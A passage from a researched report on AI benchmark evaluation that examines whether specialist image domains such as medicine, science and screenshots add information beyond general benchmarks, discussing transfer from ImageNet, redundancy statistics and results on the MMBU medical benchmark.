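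EuroSAT failed the check because every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on it, so its slope of 0.00 is almost no evidence about whether progress carries over. Cassava is in between. The competition's winner reported 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% for three quite different networks and 91.3% for all three combined, which leaves some room for improvement but not much. For melanoma, the slope is nearly flat on the competition's measure, but the trend is stronger for plain accuracy. The competition's measure suits the data because only 8.8% of the images show melanoma.

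Fang and colleagues also ruled out their training procedure and a small number of classes as explanations for the flat lines, because the same procedure produced a strong correlation with ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small web images with only ten classes. An earlier study had found strong correlations on 12 datasets, all of which the team traced to the web. They suspect that a large enough model trained on enough web data will do well on almost any test scraped from the web, but not necessarily on images from elsewhere.

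This explanation fits the contrast between the two groups of datasets, but not the differences within the new group, where how unusual the images look does not predict whether progress on ImageNet will help. The team measured how far each dataset's images are from ImageNet's, using features extracted by a neural network. The protein images are the furthest away and have the highest slope, while the satellite images are the closest and have the lowest. The cassava leaf images are ordinary photographs, yet their slope is almost flat.

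### Methods designed for one domain

*MultiBench* had produced a similar result two years earlier. Liang and colleagues tested 20 methods under the same conditions, many of which merge two or more modalities into one prediction. Several did best in the domain they were designed for. MFAS, which searches automatically for a good network design, worked well on film posters and on spoken and written digits but not on hospital records. MulT, designed to recognise emotion from speech, faces and words, performed poorly on share prices and robot sensors. Late fusion, which processes each modality separately and joins the results at the end, worked reasonably well across datasets but was never the best.

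Methods from other research areas could still be useful. On 9 of the 15 datasets, the best of these beat every method previously proposed for that dataset. On Enrico, the set of app screenshots, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.0%. Some other gains are too small to mean much, such as 77.9% to 78.2% on hospital records, and picking the best of many outside methods can make chance look like improvement. The results do show that a team testing only on film posters could easily choose the wrong method for hospital records. But these were small models trained separately for each dataset, so they are weak evidence about a single model that handles everything.

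### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Object detection tests models trained on web data more directly. The model must draw a box around every object of a given kind and label it. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels, accurate boxes and few false alarms.

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share labelled images. The datasets contain 164,149 images and 564 classes in seven categories: aerial, document, flora and fauna, industrial, medical, sports and other. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds whatever a user names in words, scored 49.2 on ODinW-13, an older benchmark from the same website, but about 16 on Roboflow100-VL. On the new benchmark, it averaged 28.2 on plants and animals and 2.1 on medical images, where four other models scored below 2.

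General models also scored lower on the newer benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, fell from 30.9 on ODinW-13 to 7.7. Its developers had reported 43.1 on ODinW-13, but they had asked it only about objects that were in each image, which prevents many false alarms. The score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear because the paper gives both 5.6 and 13.3 for what seems to be the same test, but either would be far below its 33.7 on ODinW-13.

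These drops show that hard cases exist in many specialist fields, but not how common they are or how models do on typical specialist images, because Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a class name alone would not be enough. They removed datasets with common classes and looked for scientific names, acronyms such as "DIP" and "MCP", and words whose meaning depends on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball. A person who did not know the jargon would also fail.

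Results with a little training suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the class names. The team fine-tuned GroundingDINO on ten labelled examples per class, and its score rose to 33.3 overall and 17.9 on medical images. They also ran a competition on 20 of the datasets. On the medical ones, GroundingDINO scored 0.4 when given only the class names, while the winning team scored 42.8 using ten examples per class. *RF-DETR* (2025) also reports that, after full fine-tuning, GroundingDINO does almost as well when numbers replace the class names. These detectors learned from labelled images what they could not get from the names, much as LLaVA learned through extra training to name things it could already tell apart.

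Object detection shows a pattern similar to the flat lines in classification. With full training data, the best of six YOLO detectors beat the weakest by 14 points on COCO's everyday photographs but by only 1.6 points on the new benchmark. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that newer versions may be fitted too closely to COCO. A ceiling on scores could also produce this pattern, particularly if labelling errors limit the achievable score. Volunteers labelled the data, and the team says the labels are hard to verify in fields such as medicine.

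Models also score low on medical images in datasets that this team did not select. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) reports that GroundingDINO scored 0.04 out of 1 when given only a written prompt. The best result the paper mentions for a general model is 0.06, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning.

### How much applies to general models

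An obvious objection is that hardly anyone uses a general model the way these studies did. Fang and colleagues gave every classifier between 2,930 and 46,372 labelled images from the target task, whereas a person who uploads a photograph of a rash to a chat model provides no labelled examples. They also mainly compared architectures trained on the same web images. General models have also improved through larger and more varied training data, so a flat line across architectures does not rule out progress from better data.

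Their own follow-up supports this objection. They fine-tuned several versions of CLIP, which had learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, and the largest beat all 19 ImageNet models on all six datasets. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.2 points on EuroSAT to almost five points on camera traps. Some of that lead may come from its size and the larger images it accepts. When the team compared two architectures with and without CLIP's training data, the more varied data helped both on camera traps, proteins and cassava, but both did slightly worse on diabetic eye disease.

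Detection also differs from ordinary use in that a chat model may describe an X-ray correctly but place its bounding boxes badly. Robicheaux and colleagues think general models score low partly because they do not give the confidence value that scoring requires for each box, and because their boxes can overlap. So a score of 2 on medical detection does not mean a model would answer only 2% of medical questions correctly.

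Later results partly separate these explanations. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 20 competition datasets. It scored 21.9 with class names alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 15.5 in the earlier study. Adding written instructions and example images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 23.8. The best specialist detector, which had not been trained on these datasets, scored 17.2. General models are therefore no longer simply bad at drawing boxes, and much of their earlier weakness was temporary.

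Gemini 3 Pro scored between 26 and 32 on aerial, document, plant and animal, industrial and sports images, but only 2.6 on medical ones. Gare and colleagues then had the model revise its written description of each class based on its mistakes on the examples, and they added confidence scores. This raised the medical score only to 3.9, although detectors in the competition had learned these classes from a few examples. Newer models may do better, but in this test general progress had improved results in most categories and hardly at all on medical images.

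This supports a narrower argument than advocates of specialist domains often make. Progress on web photographs can carry over to specialist images, and for large models it often has, though unevenly. Where a model will fail cannot be predicted from its overall score or from how unusual the images are. Outsiders could count what was in LLaVA's training data, but they usually cannot do this for a company's model, so they have to test it on the images in question. Robicheaux and colleagues add that some images will always be missing from training data, because their owners keep them private or because they did not exist when the model was trained. A public dataset is a poor substitute for these images, since developers can train on it once it is online.

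The case for inclusion has the most support in medicine, where detection scores were near zero and results for eye disease stayed flat without having reached a ceiling. The evidence for science is mixed, because the satellite test was too easy and the slope for protein images depended on one model. Screens have the least support. They don't appear in the counts of rare concepts or the six classification datasets, and *MultiBench* has only one set of screenshots. Developers can also fill a gap in screenshots far more cheaply than a shortage of biopsies, because anyone can take a screenshot.

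## The case that specialist tasks add little information

Specialist tasks can add little information to a general benchmark, even when they matter to people in the field. If the models that do best on photographs also do best on pathology slides, paying pathologists to write questions will produce the same ranking. Running the tests also takes a lot of computing power. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI team, 2026) cites a report that evaluation took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later stages of training OLMo 3, an open language model.

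The evidence for this view comes from research on redundancy, meaning overlap in what different tests reveal about models. A sceptic could use these findings to argue against specialist tasks, but the researchers do not propose dropping specialist domains, and several want more varied tests. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, write that a specialised benchmark should overlap little with others so that it fills a gap.

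### Three measures of redundancy

In their work on redundancy, Zhang and colleagues assume that tests of similar abilities will rank models in a similar order. They therefore measure a test's redundancy as its average rank correlation with all the other tests. For test *i* among *m* tests,

redundancy(*i*) = (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ ρ(*i*, *j*), summed over every other test *j*.

In the earlier example, five invented models ranked identically on photographs and slides (ρ = 1) but differently on phone screens (ρ = 0.6). The correlation between slides and screens is also 0.6, because the models rank the same on slides as on photographs. Redundancy is then (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 for both photographs and slides, and 0.6 for screens. A team that could run only two of the three tests should keep screens and drop either photographs or slides.

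A low correlation between benchmarks is harder to interpret than a high one. It can mean that a test measures something new, that its scores are noisy, or that it contains something other than its label suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared four visual mathematics benchmarks on 37 models and found that MathVista correlated least with the rest. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were general questions about pictures, charts and scientific figures rather than traditional mathematics. When the team removed these, MathVista's correlation with the other three benchmarks rose significantly.

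Factor analysis uses all the correlations at once. In its simplest form, it describes a model's standardised score on test *j* as

score = λⱼ · *g* + *e*ⱼ.

Here *g* is the model's general ability, which is the same for every test, and *e*ⱼ is whatever is particular to test *j*, including noise. The loading λⱼ shows how closely the test follows *g*. If this description is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that *g* explains. For a test with a loading of 0.9, *g* explains 81% of the variance and *e*ⱼ explains the other 19%.

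A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then for the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, condense the result into one number, the effective dimensionality (ED). If component *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the variance,

ED = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ².

If a suite has six tests and six components each account for a sixth of the variance, ED is 6. If one component accounts for 75% and the other five for 5% each, ED is 1/(0.5625 + 0.0125) = 1.74. In the second case, the six scores mostly rise and fall together across models.

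Sha and Zhao use ED for screening and warn against reading it as a count of abilities. It tends to be too high on pass-or-fail data and can be too low when there are only a few tests. It can also make a new test look less useful than it is. Six tests with equally spread scores, in which every pair correlates at 0.72, have an ED of 1.67. Adding a seventh test unrelated to the other six raises ED only to 2.17, because the large component shared by those six still dominates. A medical test could therefore measure something completely new and raise ED by only about 0.5.

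### Text benchmarks rank models much alike

The most striking evidence of redundancy comes from text-only benchmarks. Sha and Zhao analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored language models on six benchmarks covering instructions, knowledge, mathematics, science and reasoning. Across 4,576 models, ED was 1.66 out of a possible 6. The reasoning set BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically (ρ = 0.96), and removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, had the largest effect, changing ED by 0.30.

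MMLU-Pro also allows a comparison between 14 subjects, including biology, chemistry and economics. The average rank correlation between subjects was 0.95, and the ED of the 14 subject scores was 1.1, so models' ranks in one subject almost fully predicted their ranks in another.

Sha and Zhao found that topics mattered just as little in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A sample of 100 tasks using the same software library had an ED of about 18, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. ED depended on whether different models passed different tasks, which Sha and Zhao attribute to the logic each task requires. If images behave the same way, pathology slides will add information only if they separate models differently than photographs do, however different the images look.

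Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten text benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, programming, long documents and agent tasks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a specialist test of graduate-level science, followed this factor most closely, with a loading of 0.94. The lowest loading was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Haznitrama and colleagues take the overlap among benchmarks as a reason to build different kinds of test.

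These results make it plausible that knowledge of different subjects improves together, but they are weaker evidence that the same is true of understanding different kinds of images. Biology and economics questions are both ordinary text, so a model needs no new kind of perception to go from one to the other. But a model that interprets photographs well may never have learned what stained tissue looks like.

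### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with two colleagues from Google DeepMind to see how far a single number per model could go. Their collection of benchmarks is mostly text but includes some visual tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

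score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)).

Here *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. The approach resembles an item response model but uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions.

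Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They say that one number cannot fully describe a model. One of their exceptions is GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark on which Google's Gemini models did better than the formula predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse.

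Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of much the same data. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on the benchmarks. A much smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, has high positive weights on agent tasks and its largest negative weights on a video test, a visual physics test and the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Weakness in vision is therefore one of the main differences between models that remain after general capability is removed.

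"Vision" is too broad a label for that difference, because two of the tests with positive weights, OSWorld and OSUniverse, require a model to operate a computer through its graphical interface. Models that were relatively good at handling screens were therefore relatively poor at video and visual physics, which suggests that HCI tasks could measure something that other visual tests don't. The evidence for this is weak because the component is only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

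A large general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because developers have the money to work on all the abilities their customers want. Correlations between benchmarks look much the same in both cases.

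Which explanation is right matters for specialist domains, because a contingent factor covers only the abilities that developers have worked on and might not extend to a kind of image for which nobody collected training data. In the tests by Gare and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro did far worse on medical images than on most other kinds. This looks more like the contingent case, but one model's performance at drawing boxes is weak evidence. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether it follows the general factor. However, outsiders do not know what models were trained on, so they cannot tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

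### How mixed groups of models inflate correlations

All of these figures depend on which models a study includes. In a hypothetical set of ten models, A to E are strong and F to J are weak.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on photographs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Place on slides | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

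Among the five strong models, the squared differences in rank add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The same is true of the five weak models. Within either group, the order on photographs does not help predict the order on slides. But for all ten models together, the squared differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/990 = 0.76. The whole correlation arises because every strong model beats every weak one on both tests. A hospital choosing between A and D would be misled if it took 0.76 to mean that the slides were redundant.

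Real collections also mix old and new models, and small and large ones. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes swap these two figures, but the gap is small either way.) Epoch AI cautions that a wide range of release dates pushes such correlations up, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, but the same caution applies because its 39 models date from 2019 to 2025.

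The choice of models can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlate at about 0.50 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the subset's different mix of model sizes. But adjusting for size within the subset barely changes the correlation, so they suspect that how developers trained these models also contributes.

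### Evidence from multimodal benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues measured the correlations between multimodal models' results on MMBench's 20 abilities, analysing the 50 best and the 50 worst models separately. Most pairs of abilities had a correlation above 0.6 among the worst 50, and the correlations were noticeably lower among the best 50. The team found the same pattern in two other benchmarks, one on science diagrams and one on general image understanding.

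Their explanation is that weak models lack basic skills that raise every score once acquired, whereas strong models have these skills and differ in what else they can do. A wider spread of overall ability among the worst 50 could also produce the pattern, as the ten invented models show. The pattern was somewhat different for text models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The two studies' results differ for weak models, but both found comparatively little overlap among the strongest models, which are the ones people usually want to choose between.

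Celebrity recognition, one of the abilities MMBench tests, consistently had little in common with the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on knowledge, since most of the other abilities are perceptual. Reading a pathology slide also relies on knowledge, so it might differ from the perceptual abilities for the same reason. This is a guess, because their comparison did not include medical images.

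The DatologyAI team built DatBench, a suite of 33 datasets covering nine abilities, such as reading charts, counting objects and judging spatial relations. It tested 27 models of up to about 10 billion parameters and reported "a sharp tension between high-level reasoning and low-level perception" in current models. The team also found that longer reasoning could make a model's perception worse. An average over both kinds of task would hide this tension. DatBench therefore shows that performance can diverge between multimodal abilities, but it doesn't show that performance diverges in specialist domains, because medicine is not one of the nine abilities and screens appear only as part of a dataset on reading text.

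The team also gives a reason to distrust high correlations between image benchmarks. When it removed the images from the second version of VQA, models could still answer over 70% of the questions, although the benchmark's designers had tried to prevent this. Two benchmarks with many such questions may rank models alike because both partly measure language ability. Their correlation would then be weak evidence that models that read photographs well also read slides well.

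Haznitrama and colleagues found one image test on which scores hardly followed general ability. They gave ten multimodal models a version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.7. The puzzles also consist of abstract shapes and require no medical training.

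### What happens when general ability is removed

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the redundancy view most directly. It tested 45 openly available models on 13 document tasks, including copying out the text on a page, translating it, summarising it and answering questions about its charts. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66.

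The team then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two tasks would correlate among models with the same general ability. The average correlation fell to 0.09. They concluded that, after controlling for overall quality, "task performances are largely independent".

The drop from 0.66 to 0.09 does not support that conclusion, because the method would produce it almost regardless of how redundant the tasks were. For each pair of tasks, Gabburo and colleagues measured general ability as a model's average score on the other 11. Suppose a single general ability is all that the 13 tasks have in common and every pair correlates equally, at *r*. The partial correlation is then

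*r* / (1 + 11*r*).

At *r* = 0.66, the formula gives 0.08, almost exactly what the team found. It also gives 0.07 at *r* = 0.3 and 0.08 at *r* = 0.95, so thirteen near-copies of the same test would look "largely independent" too. The method removes what the tasks share, so little shared variation is left. The result is slightly above zero only because an average of 11 scores is an imperfect measure of general ability. If the team had averaged all 13 tasks, the formula would have given −1/12, or about −0.08, since a model that is above its own average on some tasks must be below it on others.

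Tasks from the same family, such as two ways of transcribing a page, had an average partial correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for tasks from different families. When the team shuffled the pairs at random, a gap that large appeared in about 1% of cases. This is decent evidence that document tasks involve some narrower abilities as well as a general one.

Some models also perform very unevenly across tasks. The small document-reading model dots.ocr scored 75.6 at copying text but 0.3 at listing the names, places and dates on a page. It answered every request in its own layout format, regardless of the instruction. Ignoring instructions is a serious flaw in a general assistant, but it reveals little about the model's visual ability.

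The study also found that changing a document's subject made fairly little difference to scores when the task stayed the same, which supports the sceptic's case. The documents cover 77 subjects, including law, medicine and education, and the models' average score differed by only 7.5 points between the easiest subject and the hardest, or 5.9 points after adjusting for differences in task and language. By contrast, the models averaged 34.6 on locating parts of a page and 77.4 on writing summaries to a given specification, although different scoring methods account for some of that gap. Still, a page about medicine is a page of text, perhaps with a table or a chart, and reading one is very different from reading an X-ray.

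### The same ranking at a different level

Every measure of redundancy described so far is based on how scores vary between models, so none shows whether a model's ability stays at the same level in a new domain.

Suppose that, in Ho and colleagues' formula, a benchmark of photographs has a difficulty of 1, a benchmark of slides has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 then scores 88% on photographs and 12% on slides. Every model ranks in the same place on both benchmarks, and a single number per model predicts all the scores exactly. By the standards of redundancy research, the slides add nothing, but a doctor who had seen only the 88% would be wrong to rely on the model for slides. Real benchmarks can come close to this. Models score low on Yin and colleagues' WorldBench, yet its average correlation with other benchmarks is 0.94.

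Redundancy reduces the amount of specialist testing needed. Somebody still has to run at least a few models on the slides, because the photographs alone could not have revealed that the slides had a difficulty of 3. If the slides follow the general scale, the formula can predict how other models will do, and each new model needs only a short check. That check is still needed because GeoBench shows that predictions can fail for a whole family of models.

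Zhang and colleagues found that measuring a model's accuracy takes more questions than ranking it against other models. Accuracy also depends as much on the form of the questions as on the domain. When the DatologyAI team turned multiple-choice questions into open ones about the same science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. A low score on slides may likewise reflect the form of the questions rather than the slides themselves.

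Sha and Zhao's rule of thumb for people who mainly want to rank models is that a new benchmark adds independent information if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7, and very little if any correlation is above 0.9. They also advise adding different benchmarks to a suite with an ED below 2. Of the six datasets in Fang and colleagues' study of image classifiers, all but melanoma would pass the 0.7 test against ImageNet, though today's general models could give different results. Tests that rank models differently also make an overall ranking less stable.

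A high correlation may not last. Sha and Zhao point out that two strongly correlated tests may measure different abilities that current models happen to have together. If a developer trained a model heavily on photographs and not at all on slides, the model's scores on the two could diverge, and a benchmark that had dropped its slides would not show the difference.

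## The case for testing one field in depth, as with medical images

A general suite that covers health usually has only a few medical datasets. HEMM has four, and its main results use 100 questions from each. Advocates of in-depth testing object that so few datasets cannot represent all of medicine, so the results may make a model look much better or worse than it is.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 96.9% of image questions from Korea's medical licensing exam, but it scored 2.6 out of 100 when Gare and colleagues asked it to draw boxes around objects in medical images. Different scoring rules explain part of the gap, but a benchmark suite that used only one of these tests would still be badly misleading.

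Even similar tests can give a model very different scores. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) lists GPT-5's accuracy on five sets of questions about medical images. It scored 58.9% on PMC-VQA, 67.9% on VQA-RAD, 80.9% on quizzes from the medical journal NEJM, 86.6% on those from JAMA, another medical journal, and 87.4% on OmniMedVQA. GPT-5's average score in medicine would be 63% in a suite that used only the first two sets and 87% in one that used only the last two.

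A simple formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Suppose the *k* datasets in a suite are a random draw from all those that could represent a field. If a model's scores on such datasets have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of its average is

*s* / √*k*.

For GPT-5's five scores, *s* is about 12.5 points, so an average over four datasets has a standard error of about 6 points. The averages of two suites with four medical datasets each could easily differ by that much, even if neither suite contained a mistake. Rankings are steadier, since GPT-5 came first or joint first on four of the five datasets.

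### A benchmark of 410 medical datasets

*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) combines 410 datasets of medical and biological images. A committee of clinicians, laboratory specialists and bioinformaticians drew up a list of specialties, imaging methods and body parts, and the team looked for datasets to match. The team accepted only public datasets with human-made labels and left out those that developers often use to train medical models. *MMBU* covers 35 imaging methods, including several kinds of microscopy, and 95 regions of the body or specimen. By the team's count, three of HEMM's four health datasets cover far fewer imaging methods, with one in PathVQA and three each in VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

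MMBU tests perception more than medical reasoning. Its four tasks are to classify a whole image, classify a region marked by a box, classify a region marked by an outline, and locate an object. Each task has a closed version, in which the model chooses from given answers, and an open version, in which it produces its own.

Another language model marks the open classification answers, because a correct answer may use a synonym. In open detection, the area shared by the model's box and the reference box must be at least half the total area they cover (an "intersection over union" of at least 0.5). A box of the right size fails if it is off to one side by more than a third of its width.

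### How well current models do

D'Cunha and colleagues ran several evaluations with different prompts and marking, so scores can't be compared between them. The largest covers 21 models and reports F1, which is close to the share of correct answers when each question has one answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in every column.

| Task | Random guessing, closed | Average of 21 models, closed | Opus 5, closed | Opus 5, open | Average closed–open gap |
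|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the whole image | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.241 |
| Classify a boxed region | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.247 | 0.077 |
| Classify an outlined region | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.418 | 0.086 | 0.245 |
| Find an object | 0.172 | – | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.040 |

Even with boxes to choose from, only Opus 5 beat random guessing at finding objects. Most closed scores on that task were below chance and could not drop much further, so the small closed–open gap does not mean that models handled both versions well.

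In a later evaluation, models answered about 25,000 questions. The prompts described each image's origin and included an instruction to reason step by step. The reported result is the average accuracy over the eight tasks. The table adds separate averages for the four closed and four open tasks, calculated from the published scores. The team also selected a hard set of 12,465 open questions, published 3,162 of them with answers and kept the rest private.

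| Model | Eight-task mean | Closed tasks | Open tasks | Hard set, public | Hard set, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.336 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.515 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.274 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.365 | 0.484 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
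| Claude Opus 5 | 0.361 | 0.465 | 0.257 | 0.279 | 0.270 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.343 | 0.443 | 0.243 | 0.254 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.174 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | – | – | – | 0.338 | 0.298 |

The hard-set scores for GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol come from the project's leaderboard as of 1 October 2026. All nine models did worse on the private questions. Those questions also draw on different sources, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the models had seen some of the public ones.

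The means are well above chance. If guessing scored the same on the closed tasks as in the first evaluation and zero on the open ones, its mean would be about 0.09. Progress is also fast, since Opus 5.5 scored nine points higher than Opus 5. But even the best model got more than half the questions wrong, on a benchmark that mostly tests whether models can identify what is in a picture.

Opus 5's results in the two evaluations show how much the set-up matters. On closed detection it scored 0.203 in the first and 0.488 in the second, and its open score for outlined regions rose from 0.086 to 0.345. The prompts, the selection of questions and the marking model all differed. A reader of the first evaluation could fairly have concluded that models can barely locate anything in medical images, but the second doesn't support that conclusion.

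The eight tasks also show how a single medical test could mislead someone choosing a model. GPT-6-Astra has the second-highest mean and came first on open detection, but it came seventh of eight models on closed classification of whole images, barely ahead of the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B. The team gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so small differences in rank deserve little weight, but the difference between first and seventh is large.

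### Medical training that helped on old tests but not on new ones

The strongest evidence for testing in depth comes from medically adapted models, which are general models with extra training on medical data. D'Cunha and colleagues compared several of these models with the general models they were built from, first on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, then on the parts of MMBU that cover the same kinds of image.

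All the adapted models improved on the three older benchmarks. On the matching parts of MMBU, OctoMed also improved, Google's MedGemma stayed about the same, and the two Lingshu models got worse. Anyone using a general suite with only the older benchmarks would have concluded that all the adapted models had become better at medical vision, but the MMBU results support that conclusion only for OctoMed.

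Overlap with the training data could explain this. PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE come with training questions, and developers often train medical models on such questions. For those models, a high score on the test questions shows generalisation only to new examples of the same kind. MMBU avoids popular training datasets, so its questions are more likely to differ in kind from the ones a model was trained on.

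The comparison does not rule out other explanations, because the older benchmarks also differ in their questions and format. Format may matter a good deal for Lingshu-7B. Across all of MMBU, it scored 0.150 on closed classification of whole images, below both its parent model (0.249) and random guessing (0.199). The marking software counts replies without a recognisable option as wrong, so badly formatted replies, rather than worse vision, may explain some of the drop from the parent model's score.

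*KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models on the Korean licensing exam and found a milder result. Lingshu-7B tied with its parent at 46.6%, and Lingshu-32B beat its parent by three points. The first version of MedGemma-4B gained almost nothing over its parent, but the revised version gained ten points. That revised version still did slightly worse than its parent on three of MMBU's four closed tasks. Medical training can therefore help with exam questions while doing little for perception, so "better at medicine" is too vague a description of either result.

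Even an average over five medical benchmarks can hide such differences. In *Beyond Captions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model extra training on figures and captions from biomedical papers. Its average over five benchmarks barely changed, from 62.37 to 62.35, but its score on PretexEval, a test of medical facts, rose by three points, and its score on the medical part of MMMU-Pro fell by almost four. A team that had used only one of these two tests would have concluded that the training clearly helped or clearly hurt.

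Chance may explain part of the second change. The printed MMMU-Pro scores are consistent with a test of 286 questions, so the fall would be 11 fewer correct answers. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about three points. Small datasets cover little of the field and measure even that part imprecisely.

### Correct answers without the image

Models may also answer medical image questions correctly from the wording alone, as they did on VQA. Medical questions often describe a patient's age, symptoms and history, which may be enough to guess the diagnosis.

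When Gu and colleagues removed the images from two sets of journal quizzes, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A good score on the JAMA set is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images. OpenAI's o3 showed a similarly small gap on Japan's radiology board exam, scoring 67% from the text alone and 72% with images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

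Models can reasonably use a patient's history to answer a question, as doctors do. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" with no further clues. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 when none of them had the images. GPT-4o sensibly refused to answer most questions without the image, so it scored 3.4%.

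The wrong options seem to have helped the models answer without the images. When the team replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the same as random guessing. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9% because the new options were easy to rule out. The models may have memorised some of the original questions and their options, since many are online, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct in such a list.

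*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks without the images, but asked each question as if an image were attached. The models kept a much larger share of their normal accuracy, 70–80% on average, and the share was highest on the medical benchmarks. They often described the missing image in detail. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess, so the usual check for text-only shortcuts may miss some.

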